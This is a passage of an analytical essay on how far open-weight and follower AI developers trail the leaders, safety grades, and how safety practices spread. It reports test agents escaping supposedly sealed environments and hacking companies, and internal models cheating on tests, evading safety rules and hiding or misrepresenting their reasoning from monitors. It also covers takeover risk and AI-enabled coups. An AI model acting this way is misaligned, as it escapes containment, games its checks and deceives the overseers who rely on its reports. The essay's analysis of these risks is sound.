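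The lag tends to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, compares models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on that index, matched the score that the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran two kinds of tests on Zhipu's previous model, GLM-5.2, and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the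 second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap between leaders and followers had "broadly held". Mythos 5 dates from June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Because the followers stayed about as far behind while the leaders' hacking ability jumped, anyone can now download abilities that were new and alarming in the spring.

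The measured lag can depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can prepare for public tests, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in training data. The choice of tests also matters for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Raschka puts it 71 days behind the closed leaders, which is the time since OpenAI had released GPT-4o. The research firm SemiAnalysis, using an average of four tests, gave Llama 86 points and GPT-4o 95.5, and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, a lag of seven months.

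All these comparisons use publicly available models, and leaders hold some stronger ones back. Suppose a leader had a model for 45 days before releasing it, and the follower had its own for 15 days before publishing. A public lag of 64 days would then mean a true lag of 94. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone leave room to argue that progress hasn't sped up much, but that the acceleration is clear once its unreleased models are included. The lead in private models, which determines who builds the most powerful systems first, is probably longer than three months, but outsiders can't say by how much.

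### Why a tenth of the compute doesn't mean two years

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must wait about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3) for the requirement to fall tenfold.

Threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) covers models from 2012 to 2023 and estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls 2.8-fold each year, and a tenfold saving takes 2.2 years. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which means a tenfold saving takes between 1.4 and 3.9 years. The data end before today's post-training methods became important, but even if the pace has doubled since then, a tenfold saving would take 13 months.

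Actual followers have been much faster. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for two pairs of models with similar scores.

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Compute advantage of the closed model | Wait if compute falls threefold a year | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8 times | 1.9 years | 93 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 11 times | 2.2 years | 173 days |

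Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly two points below GPT-5, but neither problem comes close to explaining the difference in compute between the two models. If more efficient training accounted for all of it, the compute requirement would have to be falling about 170-fold a year.

Part of the answer is that the calculation assumes the follower's compute stays constant. If it also triples each year, the two effects multiply and the wait halves to about one year. The estimates also count only the compute used to train each model. A leader uses a lot of compute on experiments that fail, and a follower that learns the results can skip them. Distillation goes further, because the student model benefits from compute that is counted only for the teacher model.

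The scores may also overstate how close the followers are. If the private tests are right and the lag is eight to ten months, cheaper training and growing budgets could explain most of the catching up. If the shorter estimates are right, followers must also be getting a lot from the leaders' work. No published study estimates how much each cause contributes, though such an estimate would help show how much a leader could slow its followers by guarding its work.

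### What could lengthen a lead

Matching an old level of capability costs less each year, while reaching a new one costs more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart of Epoch AI report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If a follower's disadvantage in compute grew from tenfold to twentyfold, the wait in the calculation above would be about eight months longer.

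Customers give leaders another advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicts that closed developers will gain from continually training models on feedback from their users, which a company that only publishes weights doesn't collect. It says the longer-term contest depends more on economics than ability.

AI that speeds up AI research could matter more than either. METR's staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic. They examined internal test scores and data on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Using a combined index, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain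 it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyzed the scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. If other developers really have sped up less, Anthropic is pulling away from them. But according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR said the difference could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

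Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

When a leader speeds up, the measured lag doesn't grow immediately. Suppose a follower is three months behind a leader that suddenly doubles its pace, and the follower's own pace doesn't change. For the next three months, the follower is covering ground that the leader covered at the old speed, so it stays three months behind. The lag then starts to grow, and a year after the speedup it is seven and a half months. The stable lags of 2026 are therefore weak evidence that AI-assisted research has made no difference.

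Followers can also use AI in their research. If AI doubles the leader's pace and then doubles the followers' pace three months later, the lag is still three months but covers twice as much progress as before. The leader is then further ahead in capability but has no more time to spend on safety. Whether followers can speed up this much depends partly on how many copies of a model they can run, so having less compute than the leader again puts them at a disadvantage.

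### What a leader's delay costs

Followers learn from leaders, so they slow down when leaders do. A simple model, with progress measured in months of the leader's normal work, shows how much this could matter. In the model, the follower makes 0.4 months' progress each month by itself, plus 0.2 for every month it is behind, because a larger gap leaves more to copy. When it is three months behind, its pace is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the same as the leader's, so the gap stays constant.

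If the leader stops for three months, its lead in this model falls by about 2.3 months. An independent follower moving at full pace would erase the whole lead, but this follower slows as it runs out of things to copy. Once the leader starts again, the gap widens, and after six months it is back to 2.3 months. A one-month stop initially shortens the lead by 0.9 months, nearly the full length of the stop, because the follower can still learn from the leader's existing models.

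Slowing down reduces a leader's advantage less than stopping does. If the leader works at half speed indefinitely, an independent follower overtakes it after six months. The follower that copies never overtakes it, because its own rate of 0.4 is lower than the leader's new pace of 0.5, and the gap settles at half a month's normal progress. A leader that slowed to 0.3 would eventually lose its lead.

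These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. MiniMax's overnight switch to Anthropic's new model suggests that copying matters. So do five flagship open-weight models that Raschka singles out. They came out over more than two years in which the leaders had far more compute, yet their lags at release stayed between 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 175 days, for Ergo. But widely published research could produce the same pattern.

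The effect of a delay also depends on whether a company delays release or training. If it finishes a model but keeps it private, followers can't learn from the model's outputs while the company continues to use it, so the company's true lead may grow. Postponing training slows the company's own progress first. In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

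A leader that slows down alone also gets less of this protection, because followers can still copy from the other leaders' models and papers. Followers would run short of new work to copy only if all the leaders slowed down together.

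## Whether only careful companies will build the most powerful systems

A lead gives a company time, but the company still has to spend that time on safety. One hope for a good outcome is that a few careful developers will build the most powerful systems first, and that everyone else will arrive too late to do much harm. Written out as an argument, this hope has five premises:

1. Few developers can build the most powerful systems.
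2. Those few are careful.
3. Their lead over careless developers is longer than the necessary safety work takes.
4. They spend the lead on that work.
5. Careless developers who catch up later meet defenses or rules that limit the harm they can do.

If each of the five premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the premises depend on each other, and a strong one can make up for a weak one. For instance, if rules bound every developer, the number of developers would matter much less.

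### How few developers, and for how long

The race reduces the number of developers by making it more expensive to be first, but it also increases it by producing work that followers can reuse. In December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier, so any given level of capability is limited to a few companies only briefly.

Whether a brief period is enough depends on the danger. If the worst risk is that a developer loses control of an AI that is rapidly improving itself, the first company to build such a system matters most, because a well-behaved system could help contain later ones. If the worst risk is that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, the safeguards at careful companies don't help once another company offers the same ability without them.

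### Grades for leaders and followers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares how careful nine developers are. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas. It used company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

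| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (listed as Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
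| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The three leaders average 2.3 points and the six followers average 0.75. The experts therefore rate the leaders as more careful than the followers, but still not careful enough to meet their standards. The leaders' worst grades are for existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company earned more than a D+ in this area, which matters most to the hope that only careful companies will build the most powerful systems.

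Differences in disclosure probably explain part of the gap between leaders and followers. The graders relied mainly on what companies publish, and the institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework. The "current harms" grades depend less on such documents, because they draw on how models perform in safety tests, along with privacy, past incidents and military use. In this category, Zhipu and Alibaba are only one step below OpenAI and Google, and ahead of Meta. The index also doesn't assess how well companies protect their models' weights, because companies rarely disclose this.

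Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported in December that leading models differ greatly in how safely they act as agents, and that open-weight models do worst. Most of the followers' best models are open-weight, so this more recent evidence supports the index's ranking, and it comes from how models behave rather than from documents.

Eight of the nine companies also had grades from the winter of 2025. Since then Meta's grade has risen, while those of OpenAI, Zhipu, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. Small changes may not mean much, because the institute added two indicators and one grader between the two editions. But xAI fell from D to F in the first edition for which it didn't answer the survey.

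### Attacks during tests

The index only covers evidence up to a few weeks before the summer's attacks. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, describes how agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. All three leaders and at least one follower, Meta, have therefore had such an incident.

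These incidents were failures of containment as well as of the models. Anthropic's September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Checking whether a test environment is sealed is a basic precaution that doesn't require solving any hard problem in AI research.

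On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of what went wrong. A follower that runs fewer tests, or keeps poorer records of them, would find fewer incidents to report. So although the incidents are good evidence that the leaders take less care than their models require, they are not good evidence that followers are more careful than the leaders.

### Models that companies hold back

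Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models are safe to release. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her about models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

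Her sources gave two main reasons. First, companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. Second, researchers used to monitor models by reading the reasoning the models wrote out before acting, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

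The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say what share of employees agree with them. Some also told her they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Holding back a release is only part of being careful. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that withholds a model from customers but lets it write code and run experiments has protected the public from misuse, but not from harmful actions the model takes on its own. Withholding a model can also protect a company's lead, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company is being cautious or keeping commercial secrets.

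Companies also delay releases because governments ask them to. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The public release followed on July 9. A limited release of this kind is better evidence of the government's caution than of OpenAI's.

### Whether the lead is long enough

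Two Anthropic releases in 2026 give a rough measure of how long one kind of safety work takes. In April Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which could use it to secure their software. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public. The two months between the releases is not much shorter than the three-month lead over the best open-weight model.

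Preventing misuse is easier than making a model reliably do what its developers intend once it is more capable than they are. Nobody knows how long the harder task would take, and Mills' sources said researchers haven't yet found a technical solution. If the work took three years, a three-month lead would cover a twelfth of it. The race makes this worse when AI speeds up research, because developers then have to make more new capability safe in each month of their lead.

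In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems that may be untrustworthy, estimated how much time developers might have for safety work in different situations. They might have about ten years with a strong international agreement, and one to three years with the US government's support. If only the leading company is willing to act, its time is limited to its lead, which Greenblatt put at two to nine months over companies that care less.

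He guessed that the risk of an AI takeover would be about 20% if the leading company spent its lead on safety, and about 45% if it did not but had a small group of concerned staff. He thought the second situation was more likely. These are only one researcher's judgments, but they give an idea of what could be at stake in a few months. If they are roughly right, even a careful leader that had to act alone would leave a large risk.

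When the leader uses its lead may matter as much as how long the lead is. A three-month delay allows three months of safety research if people do all of it, but 30 months' worth if AI systems can do it ten times as fast. The leader might therefore save most of its lead until its models can do this work but its staff can still control them. This plan depends on being able to trust the models' research, and Mills' account of models that cheat on tests and disguise their reasoning is a serious reason to doubt that.

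### Whether leaders will spend it

Leaders race each other as well as the followers. Suppose a company is 90 days ahead of a careless follower but only 15 days ahead of another leader. It could spend 60 days on safety and stay ahead of the follower, but it would lose first place after 15. Losing first place does no harm to safety if the second leader is equally careful. But the first company may doubt that its rival is as careful, or may care more about the lost business. Two careful companies can then race each other and skip safety work that both had time to do.

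The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a dangerous threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had established a durable replacement.

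A conditional promise to pause may still be useful, since a company that would pause if its rivals did is easier to bring into an agreement than one that never would. But the hope that only careful companies will build the most powerful systems requires a leader to use its lead to slow down while others keep going, and a promise that depends on competitors doesn't commit it to that. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks is some evidence, though only from a single case, that a leader will still do this. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

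In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic in 2025, described a wider range of uses for a lead. He compared AI developers to people racing through a minefield in which anyone who steps on a mine may kill everybody. A careful developer can look for a safe path by studying how to make AI behave as intended, and warn others about the mines by testing for dangers and publishing the results. It can also keep its most dangerous knowledge secret and help monitor other projects.

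Karnofsky also recommended what he called defensive deployment, in which a developer that has good reason to think its system is safe quickly uses it to protect the world from less careful developers. Careful companies would therefore not always be slower. But a company could use the same argument to justify releasing almost anything, so outsiders would need to be able to check its claim that the system is safe.

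### What careless developers meet when they catch up

Anthropic's handling of Mythos was a small trial of defensive deployment. The selected organizations got access in April, about seven months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to the later Mythos 5. Defenders could use that time to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a model with similar ability.

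This approach suits software because a repaired flaw stays repaired. It would help less against a biological weapon, since developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than sending out a software update. It also does little to stop a careless developer from losing control of its own system. For that danger, the last premise depends on rules that bind the followers before they catch up, and the race leaves less time to write and enforce those rules.

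### The dispute over military limits

In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from a powerful customer, and its rivals took over the work. The dispute was about how a customer could use AI, not how carefully a company tests or trains it, but it is still one of the clearest cases of a leader losing work because of a limit it had set.

In July 2025, the US Defense Department hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it use AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's contract was worth $200 million (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

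According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department in January 2026 to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on February 26.

Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but said current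 AI was too unreliable for them. He also said the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits.

Hegseth made the designation on March 3. Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only work done directly under the department's contracts and so did not affect most of Anthropic's customers. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

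OpenAI took on part of the work. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a contract that allows "all lawful purposes", the principle Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI said the department could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions. It planned to enforce these limits by running the models only on cloud servers, with its own safety systems. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, OpenAI thought its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's and told the government that Anthropic did not deserve the label.

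Outsiders have little evidence on how firmly those limits hold. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) uses records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The request is evidence of pressure on OpenAI, but not of what OpenAI delivered.

By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10, eight days after the 180 days ran out, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of its classified work had moved off Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him praising both ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. He also said relying on a single model had been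 a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

The courts disagreed about the designation, which Hegseth had made under two different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one version, finding that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. But her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

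On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other version by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department had reason to worry about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026) judged that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

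Whatever the full court decides, the department has already responded to Anthropic's refusal by getting frontier AI from other companies. Some of the work went to xAI, which had a failing grade in the safety index. If OpenAI's limits hold, its contract with the department will preserve part of what Anthropic asked for.

The dispute also leaves open how careful Anthropic is about military work. The Future of Life Institute panel criticized Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Amodei conceded he did not know how the military had used Claude, but said such use would not have violated Anthropic's limits because a person had made the final decision.

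### Whether competition rewards care

Anthropic told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, but it has since become a public company and is still one of the leading developers. Anthropic was large enough to afford losing the contract, but a smaller company that depended on government work might have had to accept the department's terms or close.

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in both safety and capability, with Google close behind. This suggests that caution is not simply a handicap, since the most careful companies have not fallen behind. Care may improve the product, because business customers want a model that behaves predictably. Successful companies can also afford safety teams and long reports, which earn better safety grades. Money alone doesn't explain the grades, though, because Meta and xAI have plenty of it and do much worse.

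The trend is less encouraging. OpenAI's grade fell in 2026, and all three leaders weakened their promises to pause. Competition has not driven the most careful companies out of the lead, but it seems to have made them less willing to accept burdens that their rivals don't share. The hope that only careful companies will build the most powerful systems depends on how careful a leader is when it builds a dangerous one, so being more careful than its rivals isn't enough.

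### The race to the top and its critics

Amodei's case for building frontier AI rests on what he calls a "race to the top". In the November essay on pacing, he explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes other companies to adopt them. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

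Amodei admits a tension in this strategy, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the whole field. He adds that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. He rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed that.

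Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals toward better practices but also toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. That trade-off is worthwhile only if the best practices are good enough, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". He also argues that if a company can influence others from second place, as Amodei concedes, it doesn't need to push the frontier forward to have that influence.

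Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree most deeply about whether careful work can make powerful AI safe at all. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but replies that Amodei asserts his broader claim more than he argues for it. If Amodei is right, a company can make the industry safe by setting a good example. But a company that spreads good practices while speeding up the race could leave the world worse off if Mowshowitz is right about future systems.

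Mowshowitz is also wary of the evidence from recruits. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values, which would give other companies a false idea of what matters in hiring. He still thinks the effects are usually good. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it has to give something up to do so, and sometimes doesn't.

In the race models, a careful company that joins may also increase the risk, because it adds a competitor. In Gan's example, each added laboratory made catastrophe more likely. Gan treats the laboratories as alike, so a more careful newcomer would add less risk than the example implies. To reduce the overall risk, it would still have to make its rivals safer by enough to outweigh the extra haste its entry causes. Nobody has measured either effect for Anthropic.

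### Power in few hands

Even if every premise held, a few companies would control systems that nobody else had. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that this could let a small group seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI could replace many of those people, and its developers could make it loyal to a few leaders, perhaps in secret. The danger grows if only one group has access to the most capable systems.

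Keeping dangerous models inside companies can therefore reduce one risk while increasing another. Mills describes a proposal to keep the most advanced AI inside the top companies and let outsiders use it only through particular products. That would limit misuse by the public but leave each company's management with abilities that governments and citizens lack. Embedded evaluators could help if they watched how executives use the models as well as how the models behave.

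Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows how hard it is to say who should hold this power. The department objected to a private company setting limits on military operations, while Anthropic objected to a government using AI for surveillance that the law has not yet addressed. A company's care about accidents doesn't settle whether it or the government that buys from it has a right to make these decisions.

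### How much one careless developer matters

Suppose two leaders each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and a careless follower has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90), or 11.8%. The table compares this case with one where the leaders' systems are more dangerous than the follower's.

| Risk from each developer | Total risk | If both leaders halve theirs | If the follower halves its own |
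|---|---|---|---|
| Two leaders at 1%, follower at 10% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 6.9% |
| Two leaders at 6%, follower at 2% | 13.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |

In the first case, extra care by the leaders achieves little. They would do better to help the follower become safer, or to build defenses that prevent half the catastrophes it would cause. But reforming a single follower helps less when there are many. If five followers each carry a 10% risk, the total risk is 42%. Halving the risk from one of them lowers the total to 39%, while a rule that halves the risk from all five lowers it to 24%.

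Reducing the leaders' risks becomes the priority when the most capable systems carry most of the risk. If the follower's risk is 10%, halving both leaders' risks helps more than halving the follower's once each leader's risk is above about 5.2%. In the first case, the follower is ten times as likely as each leader to cause a catastrophe. If greater capability made the leaders' systems a little more than five times as dangerous, and the leaders worked just as carefully as before, their caution would matter more than the follower's.

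The incidents of 2026 give some support to this second view. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety failures, including the attack on Hugging Face. Only a company that is ahead has models this capable, so only its precautions matter at that stage. Once a follower catches up, it applies lower standards to systems that a more careful company already found hard to control.

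## How safety practices spread without being required

Companies behind the leaders would be less dangerous if they copied the leaders' precautions as readily as their methods. Where no law requires a precaution, another company adopts it only if someone there wants it or if refusing it would hurt the company.

### Channels between companies

Staff carry safety practices with them when they change jobs, and recruits can ask for them, as Amodei argues in his case for a race to the top. Staff also talk to outside researchers while still employed by a developer, which can get them into trouble. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on October 1. One had been a contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. Another says he had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a joint promise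 by several companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, is not a neutral source. Either way, the dismissals give other employees a reason to say less to outsiders.

Business customers can require a safety practice by contract, and they tend to ask every supplier the same questions. But they mostly worry about harm to themselves, such as leaked data. A bank has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon. A large customer can also press a developer to relax its safeguards, as the Defense Department did with Anthropic.

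Investors have so far had little influence on safety practices. According to Basu, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus that also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Anthropic still went public. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected shareholders to make such decisions harder.

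Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a direct reason to charge careless developers more. But in November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI claims, under which they would have no reason to inspect AI risks.

News coverage works faster, at least on failures that reporters hear about. Koch points out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. After details of the attack had shaken the field, Altman promised to let evaluators in, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

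Published research spreads precautions as well as capabilities, because other companies don't have to work out the methods themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, partly to help spread precautions this way. Amazon and Meta joined the next year, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum can't compel any company to act, and it mainly reaches companies that already wanted to join.

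Evaluators spread practices too, because the same few organizations work with several developers. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it can offer one company a procedure that another has already accepted.

### Embedded evaluators, from promise to practice

Outside testing was common before anyone promised embedded evaluators. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that the American and British safety institutes and three independent groups had tested its o3 model. The testers received early versions and the versions OpenAI was considering for launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. That spring, a METR employee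 spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

In September Amodei promised to replace these occasional visits with lasting access, which he called the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that much of the danger depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model doesn't examine.

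Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" on September 12 and said OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for the work, summarized in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Assessors would examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments, made of testable claims, that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. They would also check whether training rewards deception. OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them, and the right to request redactions.

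Anthropic gave inside access to six METR employees in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic therefore shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators. At the lowest, Anthropic chooses what an evaluator sees and must approve what it publishes. An evaluator at the middle level sees more and needs no approval to publish, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information. Only METR has the highest level, which comes with the same right to publish as the middle level and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk staff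 have. Even METR doesn't see the design of the models. Anthropic reasons that evaluators also work with its competitors, and that such details would be damaging if leaked but rarely matter for judging risk.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named four assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will look for attempts to subvert OpenAI's controls. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. METR will search for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement looked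 a lot like contract work.

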